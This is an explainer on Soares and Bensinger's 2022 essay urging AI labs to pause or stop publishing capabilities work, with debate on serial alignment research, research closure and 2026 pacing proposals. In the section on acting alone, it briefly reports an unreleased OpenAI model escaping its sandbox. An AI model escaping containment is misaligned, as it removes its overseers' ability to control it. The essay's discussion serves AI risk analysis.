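# Soares and Bensinger's "Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work"

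## What the post says and how it came to be written

*Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022) is a short essay by Rob Bensinger about whether researchers and companies should keep making AI systems more capable. It was posted on 7 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, and on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The essay mostly presents the views of Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares thought that, even at careful companies, work bringing human-level AI closer was doing more harm than good, and that people who insisted on doing it should at least keep their results to themselves.

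MIRI is a nonprofit founded in 2000, and its research helped establish AI alignment as a field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's profile of *Malo Bourgon*, MIRI's chief executive. Soares came to MIRI from a software job at Google and became the main author of most of its technical agenda, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. He was executive director until 2023, when he became president and Bourgon took over the senior role. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who co-founded MIRI, became chair of the board in the same reshuffle. MIRI said this recognized how much his views already counted in its strategy. Bensinger joined in 2013 and works in communications. MIRI's *Team* page still listed Soares, Yudkowsky and Bensinger in 2026.

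### Four terms the post takes for granted

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can. The post doesn't define the term, but Bensinger did four months later in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). By general intelligence he means whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though evolution never selected anyone for it. Because some people were by then willing to call GPT-4 an AGI, he set his threshold at "STEM-level" AGI, a system that can reason about all the hard sciences. He gives open-heart surgery with a high success rate in an ordinary, messy operating theatre as one example of a task that would probably require such a system.

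*Alignment* means both the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend and the research on it. In the 2023 essay, Bensinger says that nobody knows how to solve the problem and that the field had made little progress in the preceding ten years.

*Capabilities work* is research that advances what the best AI systems can do. It does not include learning how existing models work, reproducing a published result, or selling a product built on somebody else's model. Much of what people loosely call "working in AI" therefore falls outside the post's scope.

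A *timeline* is the expected time left until somebody builds AGI. Bensinger thought AGI was probably not 50 or 150 years away, and quite possibly 5 or 15. He added that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned it were 200 years off, so his pessimism depends heavily on how soon he expects it. To "burn" the timeline, as the post puts it, is to shorten it and so use up years that people could otherwise spend on alignment.

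### From praise to criticism

The post began as a compliment to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) proposed to tackle alignment mainly by building AI systems that could help with the research. Yudkowsky thought the plan was wrong but was glad that it existed, and he wanted MIRI to say so publicly.

The result was Bensinger and Yudkowsky's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), which Soares helped to edit. It offers OpenAI "strong support" for stating a plan and challenges two rivals, Anthropic and DeepMind, to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had a plan, secret or otherwise. According to a footnote, nobody had checked this with the companies, and it might be out of date. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative front end for LessWrong, lists the piece under 1 December, the day after ChatGPT came out, and shows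 many posts about the new chatbot on the days around it. Neither the challenge nor the post that followed mentions ChatGPT.

Bensinger wanted to say more about AI companies than he could in a compliment, and people had been asking Soares since earlier in the year whether he agreed with Yudkowsky's harsh opinion of OpenAI. So Bensinger gathered Soares's notes, wrote most of the text himself, and published it six days after the challenge. A note at the top explains that the post reads as Bensinger paraphrasing Soares because Soares had no time to put everything in his own words, and because so much of the impetus came from his colleagues that it felt less like his own post than usual.

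That arrangement makes it easy to attribute too much to "MIRI". Bensinger marks most claims in the text as Soares's alone and some as shared by "Nate and I". He attributes only one view, about what would happen if humanity never built AGI, to MIRI's leadership as a group. Soares also reported that he was probably a bit less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about OpenAI, though not by enough to change the basic conclusions.

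Bensinger said that he and Soares were pleased that conversation about AGI was becoming more honest, and that he wanted to push it further away from what he calls a "veil of collegial obscurity". He acknowledged that this was awkward, because MIRI was telling people at the companies, whom he and Soares liked and sometimes collaborated with, that their employers were making things worse.

Soares and Bensinger had thought about alignment for longer than almost anyone, but they were outsiders to the companies they were judging, and Bensinger concedes that some of the comparisons are hard to make from outside. MIRI's own research record was mixed at best. When a reader asked under the December challenge what MIRI's plan for alignment was, a staff member answered that it did not currently have one. MIRI had put everything into a set of research directions from 2017, then concluded in late 2020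 that they were moving too slowly to offer much hope. A reader could take this as a reason to discount the post's advice. Soares would presumably take it as a reason to heed the advice, since in a remark quoted in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* he gives his experience of working on alignment as the main reason he thinks it is hard. That experience is real evidence, but mostly about the kinds of theory MIRI tried.

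The post is also the last of 23 items in MIRI's *2022 MIRI Alignment Discussion*, a collection of that year's essays and conversations, and it relies heavily on the earlier ones. For two of its central ideas, the distinction between kinds of alignment research and the standard by which Soares judges companies, it gives little more than a pointer to the essay that explains them. Readers new to the collection will therefore find the post's conclusions stated in full but its arguments only outlined.

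### The advice, in order

Bensinger begins with capabilities work. Soares would ideally have the whole world take a break from research that might move it closer to AGI, but Bensinger immediately says that this option is not available. He instead advises individual readers, saying that a researcher or company that declines to shorten the timeline helps even if nobody else does the same. He proposes no law or treaty. Soares's reasons all concern whether alignment research is held back by a lack of more capable systems. He thinks it is not, chiefly because the work that does hold it back has to happen in sequence and takes years however many people join in.

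The post next suggests that people who won't stop doing capabilities work can at least decline to publish it. Bensinger calls this option less demanding and the case for it even more obvious, and he extends it to announcements that something can be done, even if they don't explain how. Unpublished work isn't harmless, because information leaks out over time, but it may shorten timelines much less than published work. His ideal is roughly zero publication of capabilities research, and he counts each result withheld as a small gain whatever the rest of the field does.

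The longest part of the post is about organisations. Soares felt odd singling out OpenAI, because most of his opinion of it applied to the others too. He wanted five organisations to pause capabilities work or, failing that, to stop publishing it: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, FAIR (Meta's AI research laboratory) and Google Brain (a Google research group since merged with DeepMind). He gave OpenAI credit on several counts and rated it about level with DeepMind and perhaps a little behind Anthropic. This did not change his verdict, because in his model the effect of such a company comes almost entirely from its capabilities work.

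Bensinger therefore does not want a list of OpenAI's merits to encourage existing companies to carry on, or anyone to start a new company, even one somewhat more careful than its rivals. This advice was probably the least welcome to the post's first readers. He aims the warning at organisations and is much less definite about individuals weighing a job offer. In one footnote he even looks forward to researchers moving to organisations with better plans and shunning those with worse ones, which he thinks would push companies to compete to have the sanest plan.

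The last piece of advice, to state your plan in public, appears among the compliments to OpenAI, and the December challenge discusses it at greater length. The plan may branch where the company expects to learn something later, and the company may leave sensitive parts vague. Writing the plan down forces the organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where its own staff and outside critics can find the weak ones. Asking companies to publish plans is in some tension with asking them to keep research quiet. The authors saw this, and they accept protecting capabilities insights as one reason to leave details vague. In the later post, Bensinger adds that a founder would do best to publish the plan before starting the organisation, while criticism can still affect the hiring, the structure and even the name.

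### How far the advice reaches

The heading of the post's first part describes capabilities work as "currently" a bad idea, and Soares does want the pause to be temporary, lasting "until we understand alignment better". A few paragraphs later, Bensinger gives a stricter condition, that the pause should last until people have had time to get their bearings, consider the options, and think their way to a plan that would probably work. Almost any progress would meet Soares's condition as worded, but by his and Bensinger's account, nobody had come close to meeting the stricter one. The post gives no date or test for when the pause should end.

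The post nevertheless argues for a pause and does not oppose AI as such. Bensinger calls AGI an essential part of humanity's long-term path to good outcomes, and says that once people are confident of a good result they should build it, the sooner the better. He says putting it off forever would be "catastrophically bad". In the only passage where he speaks for MIRI's leadership collectively, he says they think that never building AGI would lose nearly all of the future's value, and would be unacceptable if it were a realistic option.

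Soares thinks the field should run experiments on machine learning systems as well as do theory. He argues that it already has plenty of systems to experiment on, and that understanding of them lags far behind what they can do. So he wants researchers to take apart existing models to find out how they work, but he objects to building stronger ones.

Bensinger also grants that capabilities progress sometimes helps alignment. If researchers had a working AGI tomorrow, they could run experiments that are impossible today. But he thinks everyone would still die, because the technology would spread and someone would accidentally cause a disaster before researchers had learned enough from the experiments. A footnote adds that some alignment work, including trial and error, will have to wait for AGI. The claim is therefore about the balance of costs and benefits at one moment. This makes it easier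 to defend than the claim that capabilities work never helps, but more likely to be overturned by later events.

### A summary that Bensinger corrected

Readers blurred these limits almost at once. A commenter on the EA Forum, whom Bensinger addresses as Zoe, posted a three-point summary for a weekly digest and invited corrections. Bensinger called the first two points "spot-on" and the third too compressed. The original third point was that even an organisation that does well "for the reference class" of AI capabilities companies should stop, and that others should not join the class, because any shortening of timelines outweighs the good such a company does. Zoe applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, FAIR and Google Brain alike.

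Bensinger rejected two readings of Zoe's wording. The first was that all four were doing well by the standards of their class. He and Soares thought this of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, but not of FAIR or Google Brain. The second, which matters more for anyone who wants to use the advice, was that Soares believed every possible capabilities organisation should stop, whatever the circumstances. Soares thought capabilities work could be good in some contexts, but not in December 2022.

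The replacement he supplied, which Zoe adopted, calls the three better companies "unusually safety-conscious", adds that "reality doesn't grade on a curve", and says they should still halt "mainstream SotA-advancing potentially-AGI-relevant ML work". (SotA means state of the art, the best results so far, and ML means machine learning.) Each modifier narrows the range of work that should halt. Unconventional theory may be exempt, and so may work that only catches up with what others have done or improves a narrow system with no bearing on AGI. The new wording also replaces the phrase "any shortening" with a judgement that the harms "currently outweigh the benefits", which allows for a case where work shortens the timeline a little but brings a large benefit.

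He was less strict with the summary's first point, that capabilities work "isn't needed for alignment to progress". Bensinger had been more careful in the post itself, where he wrote that capabilities do sometimes hold alignment back.

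## Deciding whether to do capabilities work

People who worry about AGI and do capabilities work anyway often defend it by its benefits for alignment. Soares replied to one version he occasionally ran into, that a person's research does good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He accepts that the research helps alignment, but thinks it mostly helps with work that extra people could do later anyway, while leaving less time for the work that extra people can't speed up.

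### Four claims and a toy model

A footnote to *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* lists four claims that Soares accepts together:

1. More capable systems would let researchers learn some new things about alignment.
2. Researchers can't do all the alignment work before AGI exists, because some of it needs trial and error with a working AGI.
3. They can't do it all by trial and error, or improvise it all once AGI has arrived.
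4. If anyone manages to align AGI, it will probably be because they figured out at least one major thing that nobody yet knows, that lies off the mainstream path to AGI, and that doesn't depend on progress along that path.

Bensinger gives several reasons why alignment can't wait until AGI arrives. Some errors would kill everyone, so researchers have to know in advance which ones. Once AGI arrives, people will probably have a few years at most to change the situation permanently, which is enough time for "nailing down a dozen loose ends" but not for inventing a field. Soares also expects a "sharp left turn", his name for the point when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new kinds of problem but whatever kept it aligned does not. Lessons from weaker systems might stop holding at that point.

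All this shows that people need to prepare, but a capabilities researcher could agree and reply that building better systems is how to prepare. Only the claim about a missing insight rules out that reply. If the insight lies off the mainstream path, building stronger models brings AGI closer without bringing the insight any closer. The post states this claim without arguing for it, and the nearest thing to an argument is in Soares's *A note about differential technological development*, which the post refers readers to.

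There he supposes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in separate five-year pieces, so 180 people would finish them in five years. (He finds 1,800 people over ten years more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years.) The other 100 are serial. They form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten any of them. The four pieces can be done at the same time, so the research takes at least 25 years.

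Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the researchers finish with a year to spare. A capabilities project then brings AGI two years closer, to year 24, but also completes all 900 person-years of the parallelizable work. This saves a great deal of labor, but it is still fatal, because the serial work needs another year when AGI arrives.

Losing two years is decisive in the example because 26 years is just over the 25 that the serial work takes. Soares doesn't work through other dates. If AGI is 40 years off, losing two years leaves 38, which is still enough. Since nobody knows the date, a fairer example would treat AGI as equally likely to arrive at any time from year 10 to year 50. The researchers finish the serial work if AGI comes after year 25, which has a 62.5% chance (25 of the 40 years). If every date moves two years earlier, the chance falls to 57.5% (23 of the 40 years). That drop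 of five percentage points is far from certain doom, but it is still a terrible amount of harm for one project to do.

The same illustration shows what would reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in the worlds where researchers finish the serial work, they also finish the parallelizable work only 80% of the time. The chance of finishing everything is then 50%. A project that leaves researchers two fewer years but raises the 80% to 87% keeps the chance at 50%, and raising it further is a net gain. Soares's argument therefore depends on serial work being the bottleneck, not just on its existence, and he says outright that it is the bottleneck.

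### What makes work serial

Soares's clearest example of parallelizable work is "AI psychologizing", since many people could study an artificial mind at once if they had good enough tools for seeing inside it. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Citing the history of science, he doubts that anyone gets something like general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, unless a researcher goes away for some years to rethink the basics. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and replacing those concepts can take a new generation of researchers. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

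Soares has given another reason, based on what he has seen in his own field. Alignment researchers who can lead don't speed each other up much, because they tend to go in different directions, as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth did. If every direction takes 30 years, adding someone who starts a new one doesn't bring a solution any sooner. A less flattering explanation is that the field has produced few results for researchers to build on.

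Readers complained that the central term, "serial research goals", was vague. A commenter under the post asked for a precise definition, and others elsewhere asked for historical examples and an estimate of how much of the remaining work is serial. The closest thing to an answer came from another reader, who explained the term as calendar years as opposed to researcher-years. The principle seems clear enough to me: steps are serial when each needs the result of the one before. It is much harder to tell which real projects are serial. One commenter argued that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, is partly serial, because somebody has to work out how to read a new kind of network before many people can start reading it.

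Someone deciding about a real project therefore has only Soares's rule of thumb: the closer the work is to observing how current systems behave, the more parallelizable it is. People also have a motive to classify their own projects favorably. Soares is more positive about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoning, even where it could advance capabilities, because he thinks it makes serial progress and the people doing it are less likely to publish a dangerous result. But he warns that if unusual research shortens the timeline at all, it may shorten it a lot, whereas somebody else would probably have found a mainstream result within months or years.

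### Whether theory needs better machines

A commenter on LessWrong called the serial premise their biggest disagreement with the post. The commenter thought most conceptual alignment work was confused because nobody had systems that clearly showed agency, planning or awareness of their situation, and without such systems it is very hard to tell real progress from ideas that are persuasive but false. If that's right, capabilities work speeds up the serial part of alignment work too, and Soares's calculation no longer applies.

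Another commenter replied that researchers could get much of the grounding they need from clever toy problems and small networks, and pointed to Evan Hubinger's early work on how a trained system can acquire goals of its own. The critic conceded that example, so at least one useful piece of theory came before the systems it described.

The objection is still fairly strong. MIRI's abandoned research directions look like what we would expect if it were right, although they also fit Soares's view that the work is slow and difficult. More capable systems are also sometimes easier to understand. One reader noted that the features inside a shallow network trained on handwritten digits make little sense to people, while those inside a deep network trained on many photographs mostly make sense. Bensinger replied that researchers already had more systems than they understood. That answers the objection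 only for questions those systems could help with, and researchers need a system that plans to study how planning goes wrong.

### Learners and leavers

The longest exchange under the post began with a commenter called 307th, who worried about the post's effect on beginners. 307th thought that the people most likely to follow its advice were the ones who would gain most from doing capabilities work for a while, and that Yudkowsky himself would do better alignment research after six months of trying to make an AI good at Atari games.

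Someone replied that learning isn't capabilities work in the post's sense. They had spent six months studying reinforcement learning (training by reward) and transformers (the network design behind language models) without advancing the state of the art at all. 307th answered that reading about old results is no substitute for trying to beat them. Most new ideas fail, and people learn how the field works from the failures. Somebody who avoids every promising idea learns less, and may also come to think AGI is nearer than it is because they haven't seen those ideas fail.

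The two sides were fairly close by the end. Another participant agreed that beginners should try their ideas, and advised anyone who stumbled on a real advance to put it in a filing cabinet and walk away. That seems to be the right way for a student to read the advice. The two sides still disagree about people already at the frontier, because their practice also advances capabilities.

307th gave a different argument for researchers who worry about alignment to stay in capabilities work. If the fifth of capabilities researchers who worry most about alignment all left for alignment research, 307th estimated that progress would slow by only 5 to 10%, because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and about half of progress comes from computing power. The researchers who remained would be those who cared least about alignment. They would get used to ignoring alignment researchers, and no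 sympathetic colleague would be there to speak up as the systems became dangerous.

In Soares's toy model, making the timeline 5% longer could save everyone. If AGI were due in year 24, a year too soon, it would arrive in year 25.2 instead. But the model leaves out what the remaining researchers believe, and there is now some evidence that this matters. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. If everyone with such worries had left in 2022, fewer employees would have been there to sign it. On the other hand, the signatories work at the companies whose speed alarmed them.

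### Theorems in days

Soares took his examples of serial work from mathematics and physics, and in 2026 AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems very quickly. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is roughly a century of combined running time. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

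A problem that people failed to solve for decades can therefore be solved by many machines in a week. This seriously weakens the idea that serial work must take at least 25 years. How much it weakens that idea for alignment has to be inferred, since nobody has measured it. A computer can check a proof, so agents can try enormous numbers of approaches and discard the ones that fail. Most conceptual work can't be checked this way. The mathematicians had also settled what the question was. The serial work Soares describes consists largely of finding out what to ask, and no program can certify that a researcher has the right concept of a goal.

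*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a forecasting model that makes a similar distinction within AI research. Researchers can easily measure whether an improvement found in small experiments survives at larger scale, but they find it much harder to tell whether they are measuring what they want. If AI's judgement improves quickly on both, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything by June 2027. If its judgement of what is worth measuring improves only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, so the later date isn't evidence that AI will lag there, but it does show how much the forecast depends on that rate.

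Most likely, AI has made the part of Soares's serial work that people can state precisely parallelizable, and has done much less for the rest. That would be bad for alignment, because AI would speed up capabilities research, which has many measurable targets, more than the conceptual work. But the new construction Moshkovitz described is a real conceptual invention. If AI can do the same for questions nobody has yet stated well, as OpenAI's plan to use AI for alignment research requires, the serial premise is wrong.

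### Acting alone

The post's most encouraging claim is that a person or company can lengthen the timeline without anyone else's cooperation. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, because if a piece of research would have brought AGI closer, not doing it keeps AGI further off, unless somebody else does it just as soon. The size of the effect is a separate question, and one that could be measured in 2026.

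Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the five organisations Soares had wanted to pause. On 30 November, he announced in a sequel that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the delay is for better security and alignment and that no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

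The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figure comes from the group's model of AI progress, in which the training run is delayed but research and development continue (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Researchers keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so most of the six weeks isn't lost. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the postponement.

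Other measures do better in the same kind of modelling. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also used the group's model and estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The wait recurs with every model, and each wait slows work on the next. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power would cause a delay of about a year.

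These are model outputs, and nobody can check them against a world without the delay. But together they support Soares's request that companies halt the research. Anthropic postponed a training run, and a company does little to lengthen the timeline by postponing a run while its researchers keep working.

Events in 2026 give less support to the idea that one actor's restraint has much effect. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Progress might have been faster still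 without OpenAI's pause, but the pause has no visible effect in the forecasts.

A careful company also has a reason not to stop alone. One commenter on Anthropic's delay argued that if things have an 80% chance of going well when your company leads and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping lowers the odds. Soares would dispute the 80%. The argument works only if the leader is both much safer than its rivals and fairly safe in absolute terms. On the other hand, rivals copy and steal from leaders, so a leader that does less research leaves them less to take.

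A pause may also end in a sudden jump in progress, which forecasters call an overhang, if researchers keep finding better algorithms that nobody uses during the pause. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise this objection to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies agree not to train models past a certain skill at predicting text, but they still favour the proposal. They argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the serial time gained, and that lifting the limits gradually could avoid the jump. The problem is smaller for Soares's version, in which people don't do the algorithmic research at all, though chips would still improve.

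### From abstaining to a treaty

In 2022 Bensinger wrote that a worldwide pause in work towards AGI "isn't available to us". MIRI has since made that pause its main aim. Its January 2024 strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of its own alignment research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time. It now sought to persuade governments to agree on an international halt. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips so members could verify the caps, and restrict research that would let developers get around them.

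The toy model helps explain the change. If the serial work needs anything like 25 years and AI overtakes the best AI researchers in 2027, a few days gained by one company won't affect whether anyone finishes, and only a halt lasting many years would. Lifland reaches much the same view without relying on Soares's numbers: making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the slowdown probably has to be international. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development immediately, to buy time and show China it was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

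Amodei rejects this course. In the passage Lifland was replying to, Amodei says that stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

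## Deciding whether to publish a result

Researchers who carry on with capabilities work still have to decide what to tell other people about it. They have four choices, from most to least open:

1. Publish the result in full, so that others can repeat it.
2. Announce an existence result, which means saying that something can be done without saying how.
3. Do the work in private and announce nothing.
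4. Don't do the work.

In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Bensinger would prefer that people not do capabilities work at all, because it could leak, but he would settle for them doing it privately and not announcing it. He spends little time on why keeping results private is better than publishing them because he thinks it is obvious. Every developer can build on a published method, but they get a private one only if it leaks or they find it themselves.

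Even if a leading company keeps a better training method from leaking, the method still improves its own next model. Withholding a result therefore does the most good when the researcher's employer isn't competing to build AGI, and the least when the employer is one of the five organisations Soares wanted to pause.

Bensinger also says that publishing less helps even if the rest of the field keeps publishing. That is probably true, but only until somebody else publishes the same result. If a rival would do so in six months, withholding the result delays its release by six months at most, and probably delays AGI by less, since progress depends on other things too. A group that publishes less loses little, because it can still read everyone else's papers. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to publish less, but not to follow the advice to stop capabilities work.

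A commenter on the EA Forum defended private capabilities research done to learn. The commenter argued that alignment researchers are less effective if they don't understand how AI systems learn, and that most further advances in understanding should help them too. Knowing more about how AGI will work also narrows the range of situations a safety plan has to cover. The commenter thought that publishing such work would usually be "very silly", and offered to delete the comment in case it encouraged the wrong people. This defence is reasonable for somebody working alone, but much weaker for an employee, whose colleagues will use whatever the employee learns.

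### Announcing that something can be done

Brook, another commenter on the EA Forum, thought that announcing that something can be done, without saying how, was clearly better than publishing a full paper but much more harmful than saying nothing. Brook argued that knowing something is possible is often the first step to working out how to do it, especially for people who know where the researchers had been looking. Bensinger agreed that such announcements "can accelerate others a lot".

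Soares and Bensinger don't estimate how much harm it does to announce only that an approach works, compared with publishing the full paper. The proportion must vary a great deal. The announcement gives away most of the secret if the hard part was guessing which approach would pay off, but very little if everyone already expected the approach to work and the difficulty was in the details.

An announcement can also help people by ruling out places to look. Suppose a company said, without naming the algorithm, that its AI had found a weakness in some widely used encryption and that a newer standard was unaffected. Attackers would then know that a weakness existed, that AI could find it, and that they could ignore the newer standard.

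Announcing that a security flaw exists would also help defenders, who could move to a newer standard before anyone worked out the attack. News that a new way of training AI works offers no such protection, so the case for announcing the flaw doesn't apply to existence results about how to build better AI.

### Where "closed by default" comes from

People often describe this advice as keeping research "closed by default". Bensinger doesn't use the phrase, but he does credit OpenAI with doing better than some rivals on "research closure", without explaining the term. It comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. Closure, one of his six dimensions, is an organisation's ability to keep its intellectual property within a trustworthy group and prevent its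 release "by sheer default". He describes three levels:

- Token closure: everyone accepts that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas from outsiders. Researchers can get away with not publishing, at moderate personal cost, but somebody always objects that another group will publish something similar six months later.
- Improving closure: some of the staff understand why secrecy is necessary and work in a closed group with the leadership's approval. Colleagues don't treat their caution as boasting or as an excuse for not writing papers.
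- Adequate closure: everyone on the project understands and agrees with the policy, and information goes only to the people who need it.

Yudkowsky sets the standard this high because he expects a project to spend at least a year with an AGI that it can't yet safely use to stop others from destroying the world. During that time, anyone else who had the code could remove the safeguards and destroy the world. Even if only the key ideas leaked, he thinks others could build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the work.

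Closure in Yudkowsky's sense protects the lead of a careful project that intends to build AGI itself. Bensinger wants silence in order to slow the whole field, but a company could meet Yudkowsky's standard while racing as fast as it can.

MIRI adopted its own strict "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in November 2018. Most results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Soares, who wrote much of the announcement, said it was very hard to tell in advance whether theoretical work on alignment would also help capabilities. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the rounding error in a computer's calculations, which makes the answers more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the calculation. Soares said that if MIRI's theory turned out to be like interval arithmetic, MIRI should distribute it as widely as possible.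 But it might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of systems that recognise cats in photographs, though it can't do so itself. A theory like that might speed up AGI years later, so MIRI preferred to wait before publishing.

Soares's other main reason was that researchers had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and some of the ideas MIRI most needed may have been among them. Researchers reported thinking more freely when MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats. They could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about releasing it later. They would also save time explaining half-formed ideas that few outsiders wanted.

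MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, and to persuade donors who couldn't see the work. Outsiders would learn less from MIRI and give it less useful criticism, and keeping secrets would take effort. MIRI still predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up its research overall.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI's decision to keep research private as the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the decision partly because it would provide data on what happens when an organisation stops publishing. Two years later, MIRI concluded that its private research was moving too slowly. This result was discouraging but hard to interpret, because the research might have failed in public too. Outsiders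 can't tell, and they had little chance to learn from the failure.

### Interpretability research that works too well

One reader asked Bensinger whether researchers should publish interpretability tools good enough to show the algorithms a large network is running. The reader said interpretability seemed mostly good, but one of those algorithms might be a crude form of general problem-solving that someone could easily amplify. Every AGI company with the tools could then find it, so this alignment research could be dangerous to publish.

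Bensinger said he didn't know Soares's answer and quoted what Soares had written about agent foundations. Soares was fairly relaxed about theoretical work that might advance capabilities, partly because work successful enough to do that would probably also bring a lot of alignment progress. He also thought mainstream researchers paid the area so little attention that they would be less likely to rush to use a leaked breakthrough. He still wanted theorists to withhold large advances that were especially likely to shorten timelines. His reasons for being relaxed don't transfer well to interpretability, because many more people work on it and it deals with the systems companies are building.

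Soares answered the question a few months later in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought that its growth was important and that secrecy would hinder it. But he expected that if interpretability became good enough to matter, it would lead to serious capabilities improvements before it saved anyone, and that researchers would have to go private before then. He suggested a network across organisations whose members share freely and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. He thought it was much more important to close research that is explicitly about capabilities.

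One reply argued that Soares underestimated the harm of secrecy because he treated interpretability as a search for one big insight. If interpretability is more like building software, it improves when thousands of people use the tools, complain, and fix small things. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further along in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether people would use the tools to make models safer or mainly to make them more capable, and the commenter expected some of both. At the time there was little evidence of harm from publishing. Another commenter knew of only two papers that had used interpretability results to improve language models, both from the same lab.

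Soares's rule is sensible, but it depends on researchers noticing that they are close to a dangerous insight before they publish it. A researcher who can't tell may become too cautious. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023) complains that alignment researchers were already becoming paralysed because people can present almost anything as speeding up timelines.

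### Hype and publication

A commenter on LessWrong thought that promoting capabilities work was even worse than publishing it quietly, because hype draws in other developers and makes it easier to raise money. The commenter said the attention paid to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had probably helped researchers at Google Brain win support for training their own large model, PaLM. The commenter cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, as an example of a large model released with little fanfare.

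The other participant replied that Gopher got little attention because it contained little news except that DeepMind was now building large language models. Chinchilla, which DeepMind published in 2022, got a lot of attention. It was a quarter of Gopher's size but performed better for about the same computing power, because DeepMind had trained it on far more text. Other developers could use that finding immediately. If a result changes what people think is the best route to AGI, telling only the companies trying to build AGI may be no better than telling everybody.

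Each of them seems to be right about a different kind of harm. Hype attracts money and competitors, while publication gives existing competitors better methods. ChatGPT is a better example of harm from hype than any the commenters gave, since OpenAI had already published most of the methods behind it. Soares also distinguished the two. In *hooray for stepping out of the limelight* (2023), posted as So8res, he praised DeepMind for what he guessed was a deliberate choice to avoid hype, even though it probably hurt the company's position in the race. He still thought DeepMind published too much, and was sad that it had published Chinchilla.

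### The case for telling people what AI can do

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a detailed case for more openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals, a team that tests whether AI models could be dangerous, and he wanted it to share more of what it learned. He favored releasing its tests, the results, frank descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly, and even small improvements to agent design that the team couldn't easily separate from the results.

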